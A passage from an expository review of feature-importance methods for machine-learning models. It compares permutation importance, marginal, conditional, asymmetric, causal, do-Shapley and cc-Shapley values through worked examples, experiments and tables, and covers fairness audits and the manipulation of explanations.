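The outcome was a linear function of ten features, with little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All features had the same uniform distribution, so the coefficients alone should determine the ranking. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regressions all ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. The linear regressions still ranked the features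 correctly, but the forests and networks now ranked these two above the other three features with a coefficient of 1, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2.

Shuffling can make an irrelevant feature appear to matter when it is correlated with a relevant one. Suppose that Y is X₁ plus noise and that X₂ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. Where there are data, a random forest's predictions depend almost entirely on x₁. Hardly any cases have a large x₁ and a small x₂, so each tree predicts for that corner of the feature space by averaging outcomes from elsewhere, some from cases where both features are large and some from cases where both are small. Shuffling X₂ moves many cases into such corners, which changes their predictions a lot and inflates X₂'s importance score. Neural networks' predictions in these corners vary greatly from one trained network to the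 next, which also inflates the scores.

Shuffling is therefore misleading only when features are correlated and the model is flexible. Even then, the scores describe the forest accurately, because its predictions do change with x₂ in the empty corners, but they mislead people who take them as evidence about Y.

Hooker and Mentch consider several replacements: drawing new values of a feature from its distribution given the other features, retraining the model without the feature, or shuffling the feature and then retraining. These measures largely agreed in the simulation. All require another model, either of the feature or of the outcome. This conclusion is the subtitle of a revised version of the paper, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021): "variable importance requires at least one more model".

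The replacements do not rank the features by their coefficients either. They give the two correlated features lower scores than their coefficients would, because each feature can partly substitute for the other. In a linear model, the replacements are all roughly proportional to LOCO.

The choice also matters with real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high in the forest's built-in permutation measure but quite low when they retrained the forest after shuffling. They warn that an analyst who selects features by the permutation measure might keep temperature and drop the year, which could harm later analysis.

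Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, extend the criticism to SHAP and propose ways to restrict the shuffling. In one of them, the analyst predicts a feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors. This can produce values outside the possible range, so Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each feature to a normal scale according to its ranks, then convert the new values back. They prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning they are jointly normal after conversion to the normal scale.

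They also show that when the model predicts perfectly and the loss is squared error, restricted shuffling gives twice the total Sobol index, and unrestricted shuffling gives twice Verdinelli and Wasserman's decorrelated LOCO without dividing by the feature's variance. Whether to restrict the shuffling therefore depends partly on whether a feature's importance should fall when other features can replace it.

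### Experiments on the data manifold

The best evidence for the conditional version comes from an experiment where we know the right explanation independently of either formula. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of them, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden bit. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite bit. An isolation forest, a standard algorithm for finding unusual cases, detected all of these outliers.

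An outlier is unusual here because its first five features disagree with the rest, so these should get the five largest scores. In the marginal version, they did not for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest. The conditional version made far fewer errors. The marginal version fails because it combines features from different rows. If the hidden bit is 0 in one row and 1 in the other, the combination is an outlier, even when both rows are normal. Frye and colleagues drew the absent features from the known distribution, so this test does not show how well the conditional version works when an analyst has to estimate that distribution.

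Another experiment compared the scores with the results of retraining. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from whether they had used ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and used its accuracy as the worth of the subset. The resulting Shapley values agreed with the conditional scores of the original forest, averaged over the population. This is what we should expect from a good model. If f(x) is the true probability of the outcome y given all the features, then

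E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] = P(y | x_S),

which is the best prediction from the features in S. The conditional scores of a good model therefore show which features help to predict the outcome, without any retraining.

The marginal version can also give a useful feature a negative share of the model's accuracy. Frye and colleagues found a large negative share when they predicted the age of abalone, a shellfish, from eight closely related measurements of size and weight. They explain such results with an invented example whose features are disease severity and treatment intensity. Severely ill patients usually get intensive treatment and more often die. The marginal version gives too much weight to rare cases, such as a patient who dies after intensive treatment for a mild illness, and these make treatment intensity appear to reduce the model's accuracy.

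### Hiding the use of a protected feature

A dishonest developer can exploit the freedom to choose how a model behaves on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues report that in 2020 Slack and colleagues devised models that discriminate on a protected feature in real cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP uses. The explanations then make discriminatory decisions look fair.

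This can happen even if the model does nothing special on artificial inputs. If the other features determine gender, a developer can replace gender in the formula with an expression in those features. The new model makes the same decisions for real people, but its marginal score for gender is 0.

Frye and colleagues tested a milder version of this using 1994 US census data on 49,000 people. They trained a neural network to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when the entry for sex changed. The new network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for over 98.5% of people. The marginal score of sex, averaged over the population, fell to zero, while the conditional scores of the two networks were similar.

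This is evidence that conditioning offers some defence. In theory the defence is complete, because the calculation never uses outputs for impossible inputs. But the experiment used only one data set, and it tested a penalty on one feature rather than Slack and colleagues' attack. It also doesn't show that the new network infers sex from the other features. Even if the network had stopped using sex, sex could still get a nonzero conditional score as long as it was correlated with the features the network did use.

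### Estimating the conditional distributions

The main practical obstacle is that the conditional version needs a separate conditional distribution for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, modify KernelSHAP to draw the absent features from estimates of these distributions. They compare several ways to obtain them:

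- The normal method assumes that all features are jointly normal, which gives a formula for every conditional distribution. If two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, for example, knowing that x₁ = 1 makes X₂ normal with mean 0.5 and variance 0.75.
- The copula method converts each feature to a normal scale, draws values there and converts them back.
- The empirical method takes the absent features from rows of the training data and gives more weight to rows that are similar on the present features.
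- The combined method uses the empirical method for coalitions of up to three features, and the normal or copula method for larger ones.

In the empirical method, the analyst must choose how fast the weights fall as rows become less similar. If they fall very fast, only near-identical rows count, which brings back the problem Sundararajan and Najmi found, where a single value can identify a patient. If they barely fall, all rows count almost equally and the result is close to the marginal version.

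Aas and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data for which they could compute the conditional scores accurately. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, the marginal version did worse than all the alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The table shows the average error per score in a harder case, with ten skewed features and a boosted decision tree model. TreeSHAP is an algorithm for tree models that partly accounts for dependence between features.

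| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Marginal (original KernelSHAP) | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Normal | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical and copula combined | 0.236 |
| Empirical and normal combined | 0.199 |

These experiments cannot show that the conditional version is better, because Aas and colleagues took its exact scores as the truth. Janzing and colleagues instead took the marginal score as the truth. The table does show that the choice of estimator matters. The best method removed more than four fifths of the marginal version's error, while the copula method removed only a little over half.

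The estimates can also lead to opposite explanations of a real decision. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, and added up the scores within twelve groups of related features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the combined method lowered it most under the original KernelSHAP. The methods largely agreed on two features that were almost independent of the rest. Aas and colleagues trust the combined method more because of the simulations, but nobody knows the exact conditional scores for this model.

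Frye and colleagues developed two methods for larger problems. One trains a variational autoencoder, a generative model, to fill in the absent features. The other trains a surrogate, a neural network that receives only the present features and learns to predict the original model's output. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the conditional expectation, so a surrogate trained with this loss estimates v(S) directly. Each model needs its own surrogate, but the same generative model can be used for all models of the same data.

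To compare the methods, they measured the average squared difference between the model's full prediction and the estimate of v(S). Even a perfect estimate leaves some difference, because the present features do not determine the prediction. In the LSD data, where all features are binary, they could compute this minimum from the data:

| Method | Mean squared difference | Excess over the minimum |
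|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.0634 | 0.0198 |
| Generative model | 0.0536 | 0.0100 |
| Surrogate | 0.0441 | 0.0005 |
| Minimum | 0.0436 | 0 |

The excess is the average squared error in v(S). Its square root is about 0.14 for the marginal version, 0.10 for the generative model and 0.02 for the surrogate. The model being explained predicts a probability, so the generative model's estimate of v(S) is typically off by about ten percentage points. The surrogate also had the lowest mean squared difference on the three other data sets, but the minimum there is unknown, so we cannot tell how much error remains.

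The estimation method also affects how well conditioning protects against manipulation. A surrogate is trained only on the model's outputs for real cases, so a developer gains nothing by changing the outputs for artificial ones. The methods of Aas and colleagues run the model on new combinations of values. These are usually more realistic than the marginal version's combinations, but some may be far enough from the data for a developer to manipulate the model's outputs on them.

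### Unused features and redundant copies

Even with perfect estimates, the objection remains that conditioning credits features the model never reads, as in the example of two bits that are always equal. Supporters accept this as a consequence of counting proxies. Another difficulty, raised by Kumar and colleagues, is that the scores depend on which features the analyst includes.

Suppose a model uses two features, A and B, and the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B. Knowing B is now the same as knowing C, or knowing both. Write Δ(i, S) for what feature i adds to coalition S. Without the copy, the conditional scores are

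φ(A) = ½Δ(A, ∅) + ½Δ(A, B),
φ(B) = ½Δ(B, ∅) + ½Δ(B, A).

With the copy, B adds something only when it arrives before C, and A is more likely to find either B or C already present:

φ(A) = ⅓Δ(A, ∅) + ⅔Δ(A, B),
φ(B) = φ(C) = ⅓Δ(B, ∅) + ⅙Δ(B, A).

Suppose the function is ab, where A and B are independent fair bits, and both are 1 in this case. The output is 1 and the average is 1/4. Knowing that one of the bits is 1 raises the expected output to 1/2. A adds 1/4 to the empty coalition and 1/2 to a coalition that contains B, and the same holds with A and B swapped. The next table also includes two other functions that make the same predictions for all real cases.

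| Function | Features in the analysis | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | A, B | 3/8, 3/8 | 3/8, 3/8 |
| ab | A, B, C | 3/8, 3/8, 0 | 5/12, 1/6, 1/6 |
| ac | A, B, C | 3/8, 0, 3/8 | 5/12, 1/6, 1/6 |
| a(b + c)/2 | A, B, C | 3/8, 3/16, 3/16 | 5/12, 1/6, 1/6 |

Adding the copy changes all the conditional scores, although the predictions stay the same. B and C together get 1/3, less than the 3/8 that B had alone, and A gets the difference. Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect fairness audits. When B is a protected feature and C is a harmless-looking one that always has the same value as B, two audits of the same model would produce different scores if only one included C.

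The marginal version does not have this problem, since A always gets 3/8 and an unused copy gets 0. However, it divides the credit between B and C according to which of them the formula contains, and that may depend on chance in training. Analysts have to justify the list of features if they use conditional scores, or accept that equally good models can give different answers if they use marginal scores.

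Aas and colleagues group related features, which makes the scores easier to read. But if the analyst computes the individual scores first and then adds them up, the results still depend on the list of features. Treating B and C as one player instead would restore the original scores. Exact copies are easy to recognise, but there is no obvious rule for when to merge features with a correlation of, say, 0.8. Asymmetric Shapley values, another proposal, count only orders in which causes come before their effects, so they require some causal knowledge.

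### True to the model or true to the data

In their 2020 paper *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee proposed a compromise in which each side of the dispute is right about a different question. According to Rozenfeld's summary, they recommend the marginal version for explaining a model and the conditional version for exploring relationships in the data. Rozenfeld rejects the compromise because he objects to conditional scores on causal grounds, but that objection does not affect users who make no causal claim.

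The compromise is less helpful to an auditor who suspects that a model uses a proxy, because this suspicion concerns both the model and the data. Take the moving company from the previous section, with invented numbers. Half of the applicants are women, 20% of the women and 80% of the men can lift heavy weights, and the system approves exactly those who can. For a woman who cannot, the output is 0, compared with an average of 0.5. The scores are:

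| Version | Score of gender | Score of lifting ability |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −0.5 |
| Conditional | −0.15 | −0.35 |

The marginal scores correctly show that the system does not use gender as an input, but they don't show that its decisions favour men. The conditional score of −0.15 shows that gender is informative about the decision. But this score would be the same if the system used a hobby irrelevant to the job, as long as 20% of the women and 80% of the men had that hobby. The conditional scores therefore can't distinguish a business necessity from a pretext.

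To find a proxy, the auditor has to establish that the model uses a feature and that the feature is related to gender. Marginal scores help establish the use, and the data alone can show the relation. Quantitative Input Influence combines the two when the auditor uses it to explain the gap in approval rates. But a developer may have manipulated the marginal scores, so it makes sense to compute conditional scores as well. If gender has a marginal score of 0 and a large conditional score, the auditor has reason to investigate, though the explanation may be innocent.

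Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes a more direct test, in which a second model, the "Equal Treatment Inspector", predicts the protected feature from the Shapley scores of the first model's decisions. If the inspector does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently. The test can detect differences that don't show up in approval rates, for example when a model favours women on one feature and disadvantages them equally on another. But it doesn't show whether a difference is justified either. In the moving company, lifting ability has a marginal score of +0.5 for applicants who can lift and −0.5 for those who cannot, so the inspector could predict an applicant's gender correctly 80% of the time, even though the company may have a lawful reason to use lifting ability.

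## The view that scores should follow causes in the world

When people ask why a model predicted cancer, they often want to know about causes in the patient's life as well as numbers in a formula. In the earlier example of a model that uses smoking but not genes, the marginal version gives genes a score of 0 even if they made the patient more likely to smoke. Heskes and colleagues consider this counterintuitive, because people tend to credit a root cause even when it acts through something else.

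The conditional version gives the genes some credit, but it ignores the direction of cause and effect. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with age, education, seniority and salary. Learning that an employee has a degree may change our guess about her age, but granting her a degree doesn't change her age. On the causal view, education should therefore get credit for making a senior position more likely, but not for what it reveals about age.

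On this view, features are things in the world, whereas Janzing and colleagues separate those from the program's inputs and consider only the inputs. Heskes and colleagues defend their choice with norm theory, a psychological theory that people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative. For example, 13 degrees is low for an autumn day and high for a winter day, but if a bike-rental model uses only temperature, the marginal Shapley values are the same for both days.

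### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

One way to bring causal knowledge into a Shapley value is to restrict the orders of arrival. Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige proposed this in 2019. Their asymmetric Shapley value counts only the orders in which every known cause arrives before its effects. If there are m such orders, and P again stands for the features that arrive before i,

φᵢ = (1/m) × the sum, over the m permitted orders, of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

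where v is the conditional expectation. In the first section's bike-rental example, the season affects the temperature, so the season must arrive first. On the winter day of 7 degrees, it lowers the expected prediction from 120 to 40 and gets −80. The temperature then raises the prediction to 70 and gets +30, because the day is mild for winter.

The causal Shapley value keeps all the orders and uses the do-operator in the value function instead. In the same example, it gives −40 to the season and −10 to the temperature. The two changes are independent, so an analyst can also apply the do-operator and count only the permitted orders.

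Heskes and colleagues split what a feature adds on arrival into two parts. Let R stand for the features that arrive after i. Then

direct effect = E[f(x_P, xᵢ, X_R) | do(x_P)] − E[f(x_P, Xᵢ, X_R) | do(x_P)],

indirect effect = E[f(x_P, xᵢ, X_R) | do(x_P, xᵢ)] − E[f(x_P, xᵢ, X_R) | do(x_P)].

The direct effect is the change in the expected output when the model receives xᵢ and the later features keep their distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response to xᵢ. The season's −40 is entirely indirect, since the formula doesn't use the season. The temperature's −10 is entirely direct, the average of −50 when the temperature is added first and +30 when it is added second. Marginal scores contain only direct effects, because the absent features keep the same distribution whatever values the present ones take.

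### Four causal graphs for the same data

Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on a model that ignores its first feature, f(x₁, x₂) = βx₂. Both features have mean 0, and the expected value of X₂ given x₁ is αx₁. Take α = 0.5, β = 2, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, so that the output is 4 and its average is 0. Four different causal graphs can produce the same joint distribution of the features:

- Chain: X₁ causes X₂. For example, X₁ is the season, X₂ is the temperature, and the model predicts bike rentals.
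- Fork: X₂ causes X₁. Now X₂ is the season, X₁ is the temperature, and the model predicts hotel occupancy.
- Confounder: a hidden common cause affects both. X₁ is obesity, X₂ is sleep apnoea, a genetic predisposition causes both, and the model predicts hours of sleep.
- Cycle: obesity and sleep apnoea each make the other worse.

In every version, the expected output is 4 once x₂ is present. The only open question is v(x₁), the expected output when x₁ alone is present. It is 1 if the expected value of X₂ rises to 0.5, and 0 if X₂ doesn't respond. When x₁ arrives first, it gets v(x₁) and x₂ gets the rest of the 4. When x₁ arrives second, it gets nothing. This leaves three possible pairs of scores:

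- (0, 4) if v(x₁) is 0, or if x₂ must arrive first.
- (0.5, 3.5) if v(x₁) is 1 and both orders count.
- (1, 3) if v(x₁) is 1 and x₁ must arrive first.

| Version | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Conditional | (0.5, 3.5) | (0.5, 3.5) | (0.5, 3.5) | (0.5, 3.5) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (1, 3) | (0, 4) | (0.5, 3.5) | (0.5, 3.5) |
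| Causal | (0.5, 3.5) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0.5, 3.5) |
| Asymmetric causal | (1, 3) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0.5, 3.5) |

The marginal and conditional scores are the same for all four graphs because neither calculation uses the graph. The asymmetric conditional version works for the chain and the fork, but it treats the confounder and the cycle the same way. It therefore gives obesity credit for sleep apnoea even when the two only share a genetic cause. The two causal versions give obesity a score of 0 in that case.

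The criterion in the table is whether a version's scores reflect the effects of interventions, so the table does not refute the other versions for users who make no causal claim. But a method that ignores the graph can't answer a causal question, because the same data fit all four graphs.

For the chain, the table leaves a choice between (0.5, 3.5) and (1, 3). Heskes and colleagues find support for both in theories of causal judgement. On one theory, people imagine several scenarios and combine them, which resembles averaging over both orders. On another, people who consider a sequence of events mostly blame the first cause, which resembles fixing the order. They suggest that the choice depends on the context, and they leave the question of whether such scores meet people's needs to future user studies.

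### Causal links of zero strength

Restricting the orders violates the symmetry axiom but preserves efficiency, additivity and the dummy axiom. Heskes and colleagues show what can go wrong with the XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. Suppose the bits are fair and independent, and we are explaining a case where the output is 1. The average output is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 when we know only one of the bits. The second bit we learn therefore adds 1/2. Averaged over both orders, each bit scores 1/4, but if only one order is allowed, the first bit scores 0 and the second scores 1/2.

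If we add an arrow from X₁ to X₂ with a strength of zero, the bits remain independent, and neither the data nor the model changes. But X₁ must now be added before X₂, so the asymmetric scores change from 1/4 each to 0 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂. The other versions still give each bit 1/4.

The jump does not disappear when the link is real but weak. Let the probability that the bits are equal be (1 + ε)/2, where ε measures the strength of the link, and consider the case where both bits are 0 and the output is 0:

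| Version | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | −1/4 | −1/4 + ε/2 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | −1/2 + ε/2 |

As ε approaches 0, both causal scores approach −1/4, their value without the arrow. The asymmetric scores approach 0 and −1/2, so they jump when the arrow is removed. Heskes and colleagues found the same jump in neural networks, which they trained 100 times for each arrow strength on samples of 100 cases.

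This is a serious drawback, because analysts rarely know whether a weak effect is exactly zero. A defender could answer that the order represents time. If the bits are two switches that someone flips one after the other, it's reasonable to say the second flip settled the output. But then the timing justifies the order, and it would do so even without any causal link between the switches.

### Partial knowledge of the graph

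Heskes and colleagues make causal scores practical by requiring only a partial causal order. The analyst sorts the features into groups, with causes in earlier groups than their effects, and states whether the remaining correlations in each group come from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. Setting one feature leaves the rest of its group unchanged if they share a hidden cause, but shifts them as much as observing it would if the features influence each other.

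Under this scheme, if all the features are in one group, the causal scores equal the marginal scores when the features share a hidden common cause, and the conditional scores when they influence one another. Anyone who reads marginal or conditional scores as effects in the world therefore makes a strong assumption about how the features are related.

Heskes and colleagues tried the scheme on data from a bike-sharing service in Washington in 2011 and 2012. They trained boosted trees on seven features and put the long-term trend first in the causal order, the season second and the weather last. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13 degrees on both days. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day, which was relatively low for that month, and 6,241 for the December day, which was relatively high. The marginal version attributed both predictions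 almost entirely to temperature. The asymmetric version put most of the weight on the season. The causal version gave credit to both season and temperature, and its explanations for the two days differed.

They consider the causal explanation the most sensible, but the experiment has no independent standard for judging explanations. They also didn't know how the weather features affect one another, so they assumed the influence was mutual, and some of the causal scores depend on that guess.

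The causal version can also include impossible inputs. In the earlier example of age and driving licences, setting the licence to "yes" has no effect on age, so the calculation includes ten-year-olds with licences. Supporters of the conditional version can therefore raise the same objection to causal scores as to marginal ones. The asymmetric version avoids such inputs when the order is complete and there are no hidden common causes, because it always sets age first.

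### Credit for arrows

A single score for the season doesn't show which route its influence took. Another method, Shapley Flow, gives credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of to the features, as Parafita and colleagues note. The chain with α = 0.5 and β = 2 shows what this adds. Of the value x₂ = 2, x₁ accounts for 0.5 and unknown other causes account for 1.5. Multiplying by β gives the credit that each arrow carries:

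| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| From x₁ to x₂ | 1 |
| From the other causes to x₂ | 3 |
| From x₂ to the output | 4 |
| From x₁ directly to the output | 0 |

The arrows into the output give the marginal scores, 0 and 4. The arrows that start from x₁ and the other causes give the asymmetric scores, 1 and 3. The two pairs of scores no longer conflict, because they measure the same flow of credit at different points.

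Another kind of intervention, an edge intervention, changes the value that passes along one arrow and leaves the feature's other arrows alone. When the operator in the earlier example types "summer" on a winter day, only the value passing from the season to the program's input changes, whereas a real change of season would also affect the temperature. Janzing and colleagues and Heskes and colleagues therefore disagree about which arrows an explanation should change.

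### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

All the scores so far explain a model's output. In 2022 Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley values, which explain the outcome Y in the world:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

Causal Shapley values use the model's output f(X) in place of the outcome Y. The difference matters when a model relies on a feature that doesn't affect the outcome. Any feature with no causal path to Y has a do-Shapley value of 0, but its causal Shapley value can be non-zero, as with ice cream sales in the earlier drowning example.

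Parafita and colleagues simulate the salary example with yes-or-no variables. In their equations, the chance of being older is 0.25, and the other chances are

- 0.25 + 0.5 × older for having a degree,
- 0.1 + 0.25 × older + 0.5 × degree for being senior,
- 0.1 + 0.5 × degree + 0.3 × senior for a high salary.

An older, senior employee with a degree has a 90% chance of a high salary, compared with 39% on average. The exact scores for the difference are:

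| Version | Age | Education | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Conditional | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| do-Shapley | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The marginal version ignores age because salary depends on it only through education and seniority. The conditional version gives seniority too much credit from a causal point of view. Learning that someone is senior raises the chance that she has a degree from 38% to 78%, but promoting her would not give her one. (If the model predicts the true chance of a high salary, the causal Shapley values here equal the do-Shapley values.)

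Because v(S) is an average, do-Shapley values explain the expected outcome, not what happened in a particular case. If we expect 70 bike rentals from a day's features but there are 80, the scores leave 10 rentals unexplained. Parafita and colleagues prove that this remainder is the do-Shapley value of the noise, provided that the noise is additive and no hidden cause affects both the outcome and a feature. In their analysis of hourly bike rentals, the noise was the second most important factor, after the hour of the day.

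### Features that the outcome causes

Doctors often infer a disease from its symptoms, so that the outcome causes the features. do-Shapley values are then of no use, because every symptom gets 0. Other scores can mislead, as Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show with a blood test for diabetes. Glucose depends on diabetes and on whether the patient ate breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise.

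Carbohydrates average 60, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast alone doesn't help predict diabetes. But if glucose is high, a large breakfast could explain it, so diabetes is less likely. Statisticians call breakfast a suppressor variable because it improves a prediction by removing noise from another feature. Breakfast and diabetes are negatively linked only because we hold glucose, their common effect, fixed, which statisticians call collider bias.

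Consider a patient with a glucose level of 140 and a carbohydrate intake of 100. Glucose alone raises the probability of diabetes from 15% to 61%, and the large breakfast then lowers it to 2%. From the equation and its noise levels, we can calculate each version's scores for this patient:

| Version | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| Causal | −0.35 | 0.23 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
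| Asymmetric conditional | 0 | −0.13 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 0.17 |

Martin and Haufe worry that people will read the negative scores as a sign that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Their cc-Shapley value, short for "causal context", observes the feature in question but sets the other features by intervention. Feature i adds

E[Y | xᵢ, do(x_S)] − E[Y | do(x_S)]

to the context S, and the weights are those of the Shapley value. If we set glucose by intervention, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast reveals nothing about diabetes and scores 0. They prove that a feature always scores 0 if the causal graph implies that it is independent of the outcome.

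They also object to the asymmetric version, although it gives breakfast a score of 0 here. Suppose a disease causes M and M causes a symptom X. M must arrive before X, so X adds nothing and scores 0. If the arrows were reversed, X would cause the disease through M and would get credit. A cc-Shapley value always includes what the feature reveals on its own, so X gets credit in both cases.

However, cc-Shapley values don't sum to the difference between the prediction and the average. This patient's probability of diabetes is 13 percentage points below average, but the scores sum to +17. A doctor couldn't use them to find out why the prediction is so low, because the reason is the breakfast, which has a score of 0. The conditional scores explain the prediction correctly, though they are easy to misread. cc-Shapley values suit a researcher who wants to know which measurements are signs of the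 disease.

Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear models with eight features each. They measured how strongly one feature predicted the outcome on its own, with a second feature observed, and with the second feature set by intervention. When the second feature was mainly a common effect of the first feature and the outcome, observing it usually changed the strength of the prediction a lot, while setting it changed almost nothing.

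In a simulated example with body mass index (BMI) and two measures of blood sugar, the usual Shapley values made a high BMI appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and the cc-Shapley values reversed the sign. On real measurements of eight proteins, the cc-Shapley values kept a slight positive association that the usual Shapley values blurred or reversed. Nobody knows the right scores for the proteins, so that result shows only that the choice of method matters outside simulations.

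### Hidden causes and identifiability

Any score that relies on the do-operator needs the effects of interventions, and these are not always available from observational data, even if the graph is correct. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, give an example with one feature X and a hidden variable U that affects both X and Y. In both of the following worlds, X equals U, and the noise has mean 0:

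- World 1: Y = X − U + noise.
- World 2: Y = noise.

Since X − U is always 0 in the recorded data, the two worlds produce identical data. But if we set X to 1 without changing U, the expected value of Y is 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. The do-Shapley value of X is therefore 1 or 0, and more data would not show which. This value is not identifiable, meaning that the graph and the distribution of the observed variables do not determine it.

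A hidden cause that affects both a feature and the outcome is harmless for a model's causal Shapley values, because the model's output depends only on the features. But a hidden cause is a problem when it affects two features and one of them also affects the other. Heskes and colleagues group features under the assumption that this case does not occur.

An algorithm can check whether a given effect is identifiable, but with n features, a do-Shapley value involves 2ⁿ coalitions. Parafita and colleagues recommend checking each coalition when it comes up in the calculation and stopping if one fails, which can waste a lot of computation because the failure may come late. Witter and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the effect of each feature alone, which for five features means 5 checks instead of 32. If all n single-feature effects are identifiable, so are the effects of all coalitions,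 and if any one is not, the do-Shapley values aren't identifiable either.

If a check fails, the analyst needs stronger assumptions, for example about the form of the equations. Even if every check succeeds, the theorem shows only that the data would determine the scores if the graph were correct. It provides no evidence that the graph is correct.

### Estimation with a single causal model

Jung and colleagues estimated each v(S) from its own formula. In the salary example, the formula for education is

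E[Y | do(e)] = the average, over all employees' ages, of E[Y | e, age].

Other coalitions have other formulas, with different quantities to estimate, so this becomes impractical when there are many features. Parafita and colleagues instead train one structural causal model, in which an equation generates each variable from its causes and a noise term. To estimate v(S), they replace the equations of the features in S with fixed values and simulate the outcome. If an effect is identifiable, every model that has the right graph and reproduces the observed distribution gives the same value for it, even if the model's equations differ from the true ones.

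They tested this on simulated data, which let them compare the estimates with the true scores. The data had five features, two of which shared a hidden common cause, and they repeated the test on 30 newly simulated datasets. Models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate scores. A linear causal model did poorly, while flexible neural models came close to the true scores even with the common cause hidden. Relative to the do-Shapley scores, the marginal scores overstated the importance of two features and understated that of two others. All the fitted models had the correct causal graph, so the results are good evidence that the method works when the graph is right.

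The graph can also save computation. In the chain A → B → Y, setting A makes no difference once B is set, so v(A, B) equals v(B) and only three of the four coalitions need a simulation. Parafita and colleagues use such equalities to avoid repeated work. In a test with 100 features and 1,000 random orders, this reduced the running time from about 26 minutes to 21.

Witter and colleagues go further and list all the coalitions that have distinct values, which gives the exact scores for a given causal model. In the 156 causal models they learned from real data sets, there were often far fewer than 2ⁿ distinct values. When their method could evaluate all of these values, its only error was the computer's rounding error, while general-purpose estimators were still inexact with twice as many evaluations. If every feature affects the outcome directly, the method has to evaluate all 2ⁿ coalitions.

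### When the graph is wrong

These experiments measure errors against a graph assumed to be correct, so they leave out the largest risk, which is that the graph is wrong. Witter and colleagues learned their graphs with a search algorithm that leaves some arrows undirected, then chose the remaining directions with a simple greedy rule. Graphs built this way are adequate for testing a computation but would be a weak basis for causal claims about the data.

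A single reversed arrow can change the ranking of the features. Take the linear function 2x₁ + x₂ from the earlier sections, with normal features, variances of 1, a correlation of 0.5 and the input (1, 2). For this case, the formulas of Heskes and colleagues give:

| Version | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, if X₁ causes X₂ | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Causal, if X₂ causes X₁ | 1 | 3 |
| Marginal | 2 | 2 |
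| Conditional | 1.25 | 2.75 |

If X₁ is the cause, it gets an extra 0.25 for its effect on X₂. If X₂ is the cause, it gets an extra 1 for its effect on X₁. The conditional scores include both adjustments, as if each feature caused the other. For two normal variables, the data alone cannot show which direction is right, so we need outside knowledge to choose, as with Grömping's two graphs for the same regression equation.

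In some cases, causal direction can be inferred from the data. Martin and Haufe recovered the graphs of their random linear models from data alone, using an algorithm that relies on noise not being normally distributed. The algorithm also assumes linear effects and no hidden common causes, which the simulation guaranteed by design. For real problems, they expect finding a valid graph to often require expert knowledge.

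Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are sensitive to a wrong graph. Their analysis of a 2015 health survey shows how much the scores can depend on the graph. They drew a graph for ten features "using common sense" and found that high blood pressure, high cholesterol and BMI contributed most to the predicted risk of diabetes. Smoking got a score of 0 because the graph contained no path from smoking to diabetes, and it would have got that score whatever the survey showed. They warn readers to take the medical conclusions only as an illustration.

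Anyone who suspects that smoking contributes to diabetes can add that arrow to the graph and repeat the analysis. Training a causal model took the researchers half an hour at most, so it is often practical to compute the scores under several plausible graphs. If a feature's rank changes from one graph to another, the analyst should report the change along with the scores.

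## The view that one additive score per feature is the wrong form

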